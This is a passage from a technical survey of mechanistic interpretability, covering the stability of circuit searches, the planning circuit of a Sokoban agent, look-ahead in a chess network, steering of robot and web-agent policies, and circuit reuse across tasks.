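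A departure also takes the agent to states that the full policy might never have visited, where nobody has tested the circuit. Suppose the circuit agrees with the full policy on 99% of steps along the full policy's usual path but only 50% of steps off it, and that the first departure takes the agent off the path for good. Over a 100-step episode, the agent spends an average of about 63 steps on the path and 37 off it. It makes about 19 departures, whereas a test on recorded observations would predict one.

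How much a circuit's disagreements with the policy matter depends on the task. In an empty room, an agent can reach an object up and to the right by going up first or right first. A circuit that uses the opposite order from the policy may disagree with it on many steps and still earn the full return. In a room with a pit, a circuit may agree with the policy on 99 steps out of 100 and move the agent into the pit on the remaining step. Because a circuit can also earn the same return by a different method, analysts should report both agreement per step and return per episode, with the return of a random agent for comparison.

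Besides comparing the circuit's actions with the full policy's on recorded observations, researchers should let the circuit control the agent and check at each step what the full policy would have done. If the two agree much less often when the circuit is in control, the circuit's mistakes are leading it into situations that it handles badly.

If a policy samples its actions, even two runs of the full policy will differ, so it is better to compare the circuit's action probabilities with the full policy's in each state. Steps within an episode resemble each other, so 100 episodes of 50 steps contain less information than 5,000 independent observations, and error bars should come from resampling whole episodes.

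### Searching the same network twice

More than one circuit may pass all these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple Boolean functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Testing more inputs would not settle which explanation is right if they all fit equally well.

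In larger networks, researchers can't list every candidate, but they can repeat the search and see how much the result changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this with EAP-IG on three language tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of a larger Llama model. They used the bootstrap, which draws a new dataset of the same size from the original examples, with repeats allowed. Across 100 bootstrap datasets, the Jaccard overlap between circuits averaged 0.56 over all models and tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their edges. Fresh examples from the same generator gave an overlap of 0.79, possibly because a bootstrap dataset leaves out more than a third of the original examples and so is less varied.

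The variation is partly real. In GPT-2 small, the researchers also measured the exact effect of each edge on each input, and it typically varied across inputs by about half its average size. EAP's estimates often varied by more than their average. If an edge's scores vary by as much as their average, even the mean of 100 of them is uncertain by about 10%, so edges that score close to the cut-off can easily be in the circuit after one search and out of it after the next.

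Settings mattered even more. For the task of comparing years in one of the Llama models, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 edges with an overlap of 0.086, or three shared edges. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, so faithfulness could not be used to choose between them. The indirect-object results for the same model are weaker evidence, because those circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs and poor explanations would be expected to differ from each other.

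Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap datasets. They warn that instability doesn't prove that several explanations are equally good, because more data or a better estimator might reduce the instability.

Results are similar in vision transformers. Żukowska and colleagues searched for the circuit for each of several image classes 20 times, using a different sample of 128 images each time. The overlaps were between 0.6 and 0.8, and 34.5% of edges appeared in at least 90% of the searches for their class. The researchers attribute the variation to redundancy in the model. That may be part of the explanation, but overlap also rose steadily as they increased the sample from 8 images to 128, which suggests that small samples contributed too. One remedy, used by Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026)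 in *Certified Circuits*, is to search many random subsamples and keep only the components found in most of the searches.

A stable result can still be wrong. In the $\max(a, b)$ example, EAP-IG would return the same neuron every time and always miss the backup. Li and Subramani found an average weak overlap of only 0.23 between EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method made more difference than the choice of task.

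### Discovery seeds and training seeds

These repeated searches all used the same network and varied the discovery seed, which controls the randomness in the search, including which inputs it uses. Changing the training seed would produce a different network. The 20 searches per class in a vision transformer therefore provide no evidence on whether a retrained transformer would develop the same circuit.

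If a circuit search gives different results each time it is run, it can make two networks seem to differ when they don't. Suppose an analyst trains two fetching agents, searches each once, and finds that their circuits for fetching red objects overlap by 0.55. If two searches of the *same* agent also overlap by about 0.55, the search alone could account for the difference, and she can't conclude that the agents fetch red objects in different ways. If repeated searches of each agent overlap by 0.90, an overlap of 0.55 between agents is much better evidence that they do.

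A researcher comparing circuits from two agents should search each agent many times, say 20, and compare the overlap between circuits from the same agent with the overlap between circuits from different agents. To check whether the gap could be due to chance, she can repeatedly shuffle the labels that record which agent each circuit came from and recalculate the gap. This only tests whether these two agents differ. To learn how often training produces the same circuit, she needs many more agents, because searching the same two again doesn't add training runs.

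Neuron numbering is arbitrary across training seeds, so a researcher has to match one agent's neurons to the other's before calculating how much their circuits overlap. She can test the matching method on an agent and a copy of it with the neurons shuffled. If the method can't match the agent to the copy, a low overlap between two separately trained agents may only reflect bad matching.

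## What circuits have been found in trained policies?

Findings about trained policies vary widely in strength. The weakest is a readable representation, where an analyst can predict something from the activations, such as which way the agent will go next. A causal lever is stronger, because changing the activations also changes what the agent does in the expected way. The strongest is an algorithm traced through the weights, where the analyst can identify the weights that compute the activations and explain what they do. The subnetworks in DreamerV3, for example, are causal levers because editing them changed the agent's behaviour, but the masks do not explain how the agent remembers. Of the policies below, only one, which plays the puzzle game Sokoban, comes close to having its algorithm traced through its weights.

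### The Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one is on a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square forward. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes and four targets on a 10×10 grid. The agent gets 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and loses 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. Its network, DRC(3,3), has 1.29 million parameters and follows a 2019 design by Guez and colleagues.

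The network's memory consists of three recurrent layers with 32 channels each, and each channel holds one number for every square of the level. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each pass is called a tick. A final block then turns the last layer's channels into a choice of up, down, left or right.

The agent is model-free, so it has no explicit model for predicting what its actions will do, but it behaves as if it plans. Its success rate rises by 4.7% if it gets six extra steps to process a new level before acting. It also tends to walk in circles before making an irreversible push.

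### Reading the plan with probes

A probe is a small model trained to predict something from a network's activations. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained another DRC(3,3) network and used probes on it. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probes could also predict that either event would never happen.

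Each probe was linear and used only the 32 activations at the square in question. It did far better than a similar probe that used the raw board, so the network must have computed the information itself. When the predictions were drawn as arrows, they formed paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at a time. Changing the paths could steer the agent.

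In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on hard levels. The probe for box movements reached an F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed and false predictions) of 86.4%, and could predict pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. To test causation, they shifted the activations until the probe predicted a different direction. The agent made the intended change 49.3% of the time. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the success rate was 82.5%. Many of the failures came from edits that would have trapped a box. Interventions using the probe for the agent's own movements succeeded only 20.7% of the time, even when any of the three directions counted.

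By then, researchers could read the network's plan and change its behaviour by altering that plan, but nobody knew how the network made it. The 2024 study suggested, with low confidence, that the network did not search, because the researchers had found no sign that it represented two plans at once or assigned a value to each.

### Path channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went back to the same network and found that the probes were unnecessary. Single channels already held the plan. They inspected all 96 by hand and sorted them into groups:

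| Group | Channels | Meaning of a strong activation on a square |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box here will go in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will go in the channel's direction from here |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of several directions |
| Next action, local | 4 | The agent is here and will now go this way |
| Next action, pooled | 4 | The same, copied to every square |
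| Entities | 8 | A target is here, or in some channels a box or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

The researchers call the 59 box-movement, agent-movement and combined channels *path channels*. Some cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves about 10 to 50 steps away. This split lets the network plan for two boxes that will cross the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the earlier push is over, then moves to a short-term one.

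The next step was to find the weights that write these plans. A layer's maps $h$ come from four gates, $i$, $j$, $f$ and $o$:

$$c = f \odot c_{\text{previous}} + i \odot j, \qquad h = o \odot \tanh(c)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the maps square by square. The gates $i$ and $o$ range from −1 to 1, so a path channel can be negative as well as positive. Replacing the older memory, $c_{\text{previous}}$, with its average at the start of each step lowered the success rate by 21%, and doing the same to $f$ lowered it by 3%. When $i$, $j$, $o$ or $h$ was replaced this way, the agent solved no levels. The researchers therefore concentrated on the weights that feed $i$, $j$ and $o$, and their account leaves out the mechanism behind the 21% drop.

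### How a path grows

Each gate takes input through kernels, which are small grids of weights that the network applies at every square. Some kernels respond to the picture of the level and activate path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent. These activations are the first pieces of a path. Other kernels, 3×3 in size, then lengthen the pieces one square at a time.

Let $R(x,y)$ be the activation of a "right" channel and $D(x,y)$ that of a "down" channel, with $y$ counting downwards. A box that moves right from $(x-1,y)$ lands on $(x,y)$, where it can go right again. A box that moves down from $(x,y-1)$ lands on the same square, and can then turn right. In idealised form, the kernels therefore add

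$$a\,R(x-1,y) + b\,R(x+1,y) + t\,D(x,y-1)$$

to $R(x,y)$, with all three weights positive. The term with $a$ extends a path forward from a box, and the term with $b$ extends one backward from a target. The term with $t$ makes a turn. Weights for turns are smaller than weights for going straight, so paths mostly turn when they can't continue. The kernels encode where a box ends up after each push, which is part of the model of the game that nobody gave the agent.

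The kernels that process the picture and the channels that mark targets also stop paths by adding negative values where a path would otherwise run past a target or into a wall.

The same kernels also undo bad paths, because they spread negative activations as well as positive ones. In one 20×20 level, a path grew backward from the target to a junction and continued upward, which represents a box moving down. It turned at one wall and then hit another. The activation at the second wall became strongly negative, and the negative activation spread back along the path until another branch from the junction replaced it and reached the box.

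To test this explanation, the researchers made the negative values near the wall positive. The path then went straight through the wall. They repeated the edit on 512 levels, in cases where part of the path had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. The edit prevented the weakening 85% of the time in long-term channels but only 49% of the time in short-term ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels. That is plausible, but they did not rerun the test without those cases.

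### One box with two routes

In one of the paper's examples, a single box is above and to the left of its target. The box can reach the target by going down and then right, or right and then down, and the two routes are equally long. Steps and ticks are numbered from zero.

1. At step 0, tick 1, both routes are already visible. The kernels that respond to the picture have activated squares near the box and the target, and on the box's own square the "down" and "right" channels are about equally active.
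2. Over the next ticks, the kernels lengthen both routes from both ends, add the turns, and stop at the box, the target and the walls.
3. Meanwhile the two directions compete. On every square, each short-term channel tends to strengthen itself and weaken the channels for other directions. "Down" strengthens itself slightly more than "right" does, which breaks the tie. By step 1, tick 2, "down" has won on the box's square.
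4. The extension kernels spread the result along both routes until step 2, tick 1. The route that starts with "down" becomes stable, and the other fades.

A small bias is enough to produce a clear winner. As a made-up example, suppose both channels start at 0.5. In each round, "down" is multiplied by 1.1 and "right" by 1, and each loses half of the other's previous value. After three rounds, "down" is at 0.18 and "right" has reached zero. In the network, other inputs keep the winner high. When the researchers set the kernels between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active, as their explanation predicts.

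The agent still has to turn the plan for the box into its own move. To push a box down, it must stand on the square above, so an agent-movement channel copies the box's "down" path shifted up by one square. Agent-movement channels also have their own extension kernels, which find a path from the agent to the box. The local next-action channels pick out the step that starts on the agent's current square, the pooled channels copy it across the grid, and the final block turns it into an action. After the agent or a box moves, the new picture erases the completed step from the plan.

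The agent usually takes short routes because paths grow about one square per convolution, so a short path connects first. This process doesn't measure the length of a route. If this account is right, giving a long path a head start should make the agent choose it. The researchers started the network with two partly drawn paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The agent took the longer one. When they left the longer path three squares short instead, the agent took the shorter one. This is good evidence for the account, which correctly predicted a choice that makes the agent play worse.

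### How much of the agent this explains

To test whether the path channels hold the plan, the researchers erased each channel's stored value at every step and recomputed it from the previous observation alone. Each channel could still react to the current position but not carry a plan from one move to the next.

| Channels treated this way | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
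| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

The last row can be compared directly with the result for the 37 other channels because both cover the same number of channels. Path channels mattered about four times as much. However, the test measures only how much the network depends on a channel's old values, which is different from the channel's overall importance. The 37 other channels include the pooled next-action channels, and editing those changed the agent's action 99.7% of the time. Losing their old values does little harm because the network recomputes them at each move. The test also doesn't show whether the path channels are sufficient on their own, because the rest of the network kept running.

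Directly editing the box-movement path channels also changed the agent's action 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probes, though the error ranges overlap. For agent movements, the rates were 53.2% for the channels and 20.7% for the probe. The researchers attribute the gap to the probes also using channels that merely correlate with the plan. They add that agent-movement channels only have an effect when the agent isn't pushing a box, and that they did not limit the test to those cases.

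The labels are far from a complete description of the channels. The researchers used a linear model to predict each channel's activation from the board and the future moves that the labels refer to. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was 66% for box-movement channels, 51% for agent-movement channels and 48% for combined ones. These figures are lower bounds, because a linear model can't capture how a plan develops or include routes that the agent rejected. Even so, the channels may also do things that the labels don't describe.

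Some of the agent's behaviour also remains unexplained:

- The agent sometimes carries out part of the plan for one box, switches to a second, and then returns to the first, which shortens its walk. The account does not cover how or when it switches.
- Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which plan it chooses, even when this has nothing to do with which plan is best.
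- The 21 channels without a label have no known function.

These findings partly overturn the 2024 study's view that the network does not search, because the network holds two routes at once and selects between them. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. It is less clear whether the agent searches in the usual sense. The 2024 paper defines search as choosing the plan with the highest predicted value. The strength of a path channel is an odd value, since the agent loses 0.1 points with every step but a long path is no weaker than a short one.

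Still, this is a rare case of an algorithm traced through a policy's weights, and the main parts turned up again in four networks trained from other seeds. The researchers also used their understanding of the kernels to make the agent solve much larger levels. The circuit involves 59 of the 96 channels, but its description is compact because much the same kernels recur in all four directions. The network's layout also helped a great deal, since every activation belongs to a particular square and a person can look at a map of the plan. A policy that compresses its observations into a single list of numbers would be much harder to interpret in this way.

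### A maze solver

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a convolutional network that guides a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse sometimes heads for it and sometimes for the corner, so the network seems to have learned more than one goal.

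The researchers identified eleven channels that track where the cheese is. They could partly control where the mouse went by manually editing these channels or replacing their activations with those from a different maze. They concluded that the network represents its goal redundantly, which would explain why editing some of the channels is not always enough.

The network's goal can be read from the eleven channels, and editing them changes its behaviour. They show where the network stores the goal, but not how it finds a route to it. A trace like the one in Sokoban would also have to identify the weights that turn the cheese's position into a route.

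### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through future positions. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search. It picks a move in a single pass and still has a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats the 64 squares of the board as a language model treats tokens, so a researcher can patch the activations of one square at a time. The study used a version finetuned to take only the current board as input. The original also takes earlier boards, which would make corrupted positions harder to construct. A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), uses the same finetuned version.

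Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, the square h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the rook has not moved yet.

They tested this by activation patching. To create the corrupted input, they looked for a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's top move but barely affected the weaker network's output. Such a change should mainly affect a network that accounts for its consequences.

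Patching the square where the player's *next* move would land, at layer 10, lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among 61 other squares, leaving out the square where the first move lands and the square they had changed. This averaged only 0.55.

One attention head in the twelfth layer seems to carry this information from the later move's square to the first move's square. Setting the attention weight between those squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. Many other heads attend along the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook, and may help compute what a piece could do from its future square. A probe could also identify, with 92%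 accuracy, the move the player would make after the opponent's reply.

The study shows that information about a later move causally affects the network's choice of current move, and identifies one of the heads that carries it. It does not show how the network generates or compares candidate moves. The puzzles were chosen to need look-ahead, so the results do not show how often the network uses it in ordinary positions. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. These made up 17% of the selected puzzles, compared with 53% of the original set.

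*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analyses on puzzles the network gets wrong. In these "forgotten" puzzles, the network stops favouring the correct move but still gives it some probability. The study concludes that the look-ahead still works in these cases, but learned priors override it. A circuit can therefore run normally without determining what the policy does, and someone who monitored only the look-ahead circuit would wrongly expect the network to play the correct move.

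### Robot policies built on vision-language models

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy built on a model already trained on images and text. It takes camera images and a written instruction, and outputs movements. These policies have billions of parameters, and nobody has traced the circuits in one as thoroughly as those in the Sokoban agent.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for neurons connected with words such as "slow" or "up". The output of an MLP block is a weighted sum

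$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is a fixed vector. Each $w_i$ makes some tokens more likely at the output, so one can list the tokens it favours most. The researchers collected neurons whose lists shared a theme, and then held their activations at a constant value while the robot worked.

The simulation experiments used OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, on ten household tasks. The robot's hand moved 28% further on average when "fast" neurons were held on than when "slow" neurons were. The effect varied widely between settings and was slightly negative in at least one.

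The researchers also tested a smaller model, π0-FAST, on a real robot arm. They had finetuned it on demonstrations that varied in height or speed, with instructions that didn't mention the variation. Keeping "low" neurons active produced the lowest movements, and keeping "slow" neurons active produced the slowest. Activating "high", "fast" or random neurons made little difference compared with no intervention, as did adding the word to the instruction. Each condition had only ten runs. In the speed test, the robot always carried out the unedited model's actions, while the researchers recorded what the edited models would have done. The slowing is therefore a difference between predicted actions on the same observations, and the study does not show whether a steered arm would complete the task.

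The neurons have interpretable meanings, and activating some of them changes the robot's behaviour. But the researchers chose them for their meanings and did not search for the neurons that normally control speed. A robot could slow down when someone activates its "slow" neurons but use different neurons to regulate its speed in normal operation.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, asked where written instructions affect a robot's movements. They studied two recent models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, on 10,000 recorded moments from ten simulated tasks. Both models have a separate module that generates movements, which the researchers call the action expert. They corrupted the instruction in five ways:

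- replacing a word with a synonym
- replacing a word with a more general one, such as "fruit" for "apple"
- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right"
- naming an object that isn't in the scene
- deleting the instruction

The researchers then patched activations in the action expert, one layer at a time, and measured how far its output was from the recorded movement. Reversed directions had the largest effects in the early layers. Deleting the instruction also mattered, but naming a missing object had surprisingly little effect. In GR00T N1.7, instructions acted mostly through the early layers, in a repeating pattern that matches where the action expert receives input from the language model. In π0.5, the effects were spread over the earliest layers and some later ones. The two models differ in many ways, so the researchers treat the link between these patterns and architecture as a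 hypothesis.

The results do not show that either model understands directions, because any difference from the recorded movement counts as an effect. If someone changes "left" to "right", a correct move to the right and a confused response both count. The study also works with whole layers, so it shows only roughly where instructions have a causal effect, and nobody has yet traced how a word in the instruction produces a movement.

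Its most useful result for circuit searches is a comparison of attribution patching, a fast gradient-based estimate, with true activation patching. The correlation between the two was 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 in π0.5, which is no better than chance. For reversed directions, the estimate was positive but the true effect was negative. A circuit for π0.5 based on attribution scores alone could therefore be largely wrong, and an analyst would have to check the estimates against activation patching before using them on a new policy.

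### A web agent that invents page elements

Some agents are language models that act by writing commands. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied one that browses live websites, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each step, the model gets a list of the actions available on the page and has to choose one. Of the 2,071 actions it wrote, 32.6% weren't on the list. Typically, it tried to use a search box that the page didn't have.

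A probe could often predict when the model would invent an action. Using activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, it reached an AUC of 0.80, meaning it would rank an invented action as riskier than a valid one 80% of the time. The researchers then shifted the model's activations along a direction from a similar probe, at the point where the model starts to name the page element. This corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. At those rates, the share of invented actions in the whole dataset would fall from 32.6% to about 10%, though an action on the list can still be the wrong one to take.

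The steering has a strong effect, but it lost much of that effect when the researchers changed the action list from JSON, a common data format, to a numbered list. The direction seems to depend partly on how the list is written, not only on whether the model is about to invent something.

The search for a circuit was much less successful. The best intervention on particular components strengthened all the attention heads in layer 22 and halved the output of the MLP blocks in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones, which would lower the overall share of invented actions by only about one percentage point. Amplifying single MLP blocks caused errors, but these were strings of nonsense rather than plausible-looking search boxes. The researchers conclude that the computation is spread over many components.

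The researchers also could not identify which feature of the action list caused the model's errors, although patching showed that the list had a large effect. In about half of the valid steps, the model had already used the same page element, and when the researchers corrupted the list in those steps, the model recovered the element from its record of past actions. They tried to build matched pairs for patching by deleting the valid action that the model had chosen, but this led to an invented action only 38% of the time. After a single step, the two runs had diverged too far to compare.

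## Do different tasks in one network use the same circuit?

Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit explains how a language model completes one kind of sentence. If a network had a separate circuit for every task, a full list of its circuits might be no easier to understand than the network itself. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) raised this worry in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* and looked for a second task that a language model might solve with the same parts.

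### Two tasks in GPT-2 Medium

In Merullo and colleagues' second task, the prompt gives one solved example, lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ends with a question about the pencil's colour. Both this task and "John gave a drink to" require the model to copy one item from the prompt and ignore the other candidates, although the prompts look very different. Merullo and colleagues chose the task because of this similarity, so their result shows that two tasks can share a circuit but doesn't show that most tasks do.

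GPT-2 small is bad at naming the colours, so they used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads. They first found the indirect-object circuit again in the larger model, with small differences. Then they traced the circuit for coloured objects:

1. At the second "pencil", duplicate-token and induction heads detect the first one.
2. Three heads, which the researchers call content gatherers, carry information about the object in question to the end of the prompt.
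3. Mover heads attend to the colour words and copy one of them to the output.

Step 2 is the main difference. In the indirect-object task, inhibition heads steer the movers away from one name, while in the colour task the content gatherers steer them towards one colour. To check the content gatherers' role, the researchers stopped them from attending to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as guessing among three colours. The same edit to randomly chosen heads in the same layers had no effect.

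The two circuits share 25 of their 32 distinct heads, a Jaccard overlap of 0.78. Three inhibition heads and a negative mover appear only in the indirect-object circuit, and the three content gatherers appear only in the other circuit.

Merullo and colleagues then tested whether the heads shared by the two tasks also work together in the same way. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours, which gave the movers no useful signal. If the inhibition heads and movers form a reusable unit, it should work once the inhibition heads attend to the right places. The researchers forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

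The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers used the correct answer to decide which colours the heads should suppress. The negative mover lowers the score of whatever it attends to, and editing that head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. The effect on the mover heads is better evidence, because the researchers didn't edit those heads. On examples the model already got right, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The account of the indirect-object circuit predicts both changes. The link from inhibition heads to movers therefore works on a very different kind of prompt, though the unedited model doesn't use it to name colours.

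The overlap was smaller in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on the output in each task. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Four of XL's ten indirect-object heads still acted as movers in both tasks, but they were not among the ten most important for the other task. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more paths available. A cut-off of ten heads is also stricter in a larger model, since it covers 2.6% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium but 0.8% in GPT-2 XL, and this alone could lower the overlap.

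### Circuits for editing strings

*Circuit Compositions* studies tasks designed to be related. The researchers trained a 58-million-parameter transformer to perform ten operations on strings of symbols. For example, "copy" returns the string unchanged, "repeat" returns it twice, "echo" adds a second copy of the last symbol, "swap" exchanges the first and last symbols, and "shift" moves the first symbol to the end. For each operation, they then learned a mask over the network's neurons and replaced the activations of the neurons it removed with averages.

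Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard overlap between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42, which seems natural because all three operations rearrange the string. But these circuits were worse than several others at performing operations besides their own, so overlap was a poor predictor of whether one circuit could perform another's operation.

The study also shows how a circuit can seem to transfer when it doesn't. On the swap task, the copy circuit's faithfulness was 0.64 over the whole output, but only 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different answers. Swapping leaves the middle of the string unchanged, so the copy circuit scores well there without swapping anything. The same could happen with the fetching agent in MiniGrid. If the red and blue objects are both to the north, the agent should go north whichever colour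 it is asked for, and the red circuit will look as if it can fetch blue objects. An analyst should score it on the steps where the two requests call for different actions.

The researchers also combined pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron that appeared in either one. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could perform echo, but their union did so with 78% accuracy. The union of swap and reverse performed shift with 33% accuracy. The same union was only 45% accurate on reversal, compared with up to 96% for the reverse circuit alone.

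These results suggest some modularity, but it is unclear how the unions work. Repeating a string and reversing it, in either order, does not produce echo. The researchers suggest that adding the second circuit moves the activations into a range that already corresponds to another operation in the model. A union may also do better because it contains more neurons than either of its parts. One could test this by adding an equal number of neurons from outside the reverse circuit to the repeat circuit and measuring how well it performs echo.

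### Evidence against reuse

But when Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber learned weight masks for subtasks in trained networks in 2021, they found that the networks did not reuse most of the subnetworks across tasks, according to Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues call the evidence as a whole mixed, also citing later work by Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, who found that language and vision models often do break tasks down into modular subnetworks.

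Masks over weights can differ even if the tasks share a mechanism. If a network has two routes for the same computation, as in the example with $\max(a, b)$, one search may keep the first route and another the second. The result also depends on the size of the components compared. Two tasks can use the same attention head but different weights inside it, so comparing heads would show reuse but comparing weights would not.

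### How much overlap is a lot?

Two circuits that each keep a random fraction $p$ of a network's components still have a Jaccard overlap of about $p/(2-p)$. This is because a given component is in both with probability $p^2$ and in at least one with probability $2p - p^2$. The overlap rises quickly with $p$:

| Fraction kept, $p$ | Overlap by chance |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 0.67 | 0.50 |
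| 0.87 | 0.77 |

In GPT-2 Medium, each circuit contains about 7.5% of the heads, so the overlap expected by chance is about 0.04, far below the actual 0.78. The string-editing results are less clear. The largest of those circuits keeps 39% of the neurons, so chance would give an overlap of at most 0.24. Overlaps of 0.20 to 0.30 may be only slightly above chance, though those between reverse, swap and shift are clearly higher.

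But this baseline may still be too low, because circuits don't draw evenly from the network. Suppose two circuits each keep 60% of the neurons in the same half of a network and none in the other half. Each keeps 30% overall, which gives a chance overlap of 0.18. Within the half they use, $p$ is 0.6, so the chance overlap is actually 0.43. The copy circuit is similarly uneven. In the part of the network that writes the output, it keeps most neurons in the modules that read the encoded input and almost none in the other modules. If the circuits for reverse, swap and shift are just as uneven, much of their overlap could be due to chance. A fair baseline would pick neurons at random within each module, matching the number each circuit keeps there.

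### Components that every task needs

The circuits for two tasks may overlap far more than chance predicts only because every task needs the same parts. Li and Subramani tested for this in five language models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, easy science exam questions, and hard ones.

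For each task, they took 1,000 examples and found a circuit for each example, made up of the top 10% of components. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. They did this with two search methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and at two scales. At the coarse scale, the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, with 234 to 1,188 per model. At the fine scale, they were single neurons in the MLP blocks, with at least 229,000 per model.

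To see whether a task uses the same components from one example to the next, they measured reuse, which is the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. If $S$ is the task's circuit and $C_i$ is the circuit for example $i$, then

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To see whether a circuit matters more to its own task than to others, they measured a specificity gap. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be how far accuracy on task $A$ falls when one removes task $B$'s circuit. With $k$ tasks, the gap for task $A$ is

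$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

For example, suppose removing the fetching agent's red circuit lowers its success at fetching red objects by 60 points, and removing the blue, purple and grey circuits lowers it by 55, 50 and 45. The average drop for the other three circuits is 50 points, so the gap is 10 points.

In the table, reuse is the median over models and tasks, and the other two columns are averages. Necessity again compares the circuit with a matched random set.

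| Components | Search method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

At the coarse scale, the same components recurred across examples of a task, but removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. When individual neurons were removed instead, a task's own neurons mattered far more than another task's, but few of them recurred from one example to the next.

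The first row is the most informative, because those circuits were much more necessary than random components but hardly specific. Removing the coarse RelP circuits did little more damage than removing random components, so one wouldn't expect them to be very specific.

Most of the coarse overlap came from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads that seemed to have general roles. One sent 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern in inactive heads. Another attended to the tokens relevant to each task, such as the digits in an addition problem or the names in an indirect-object sentence.

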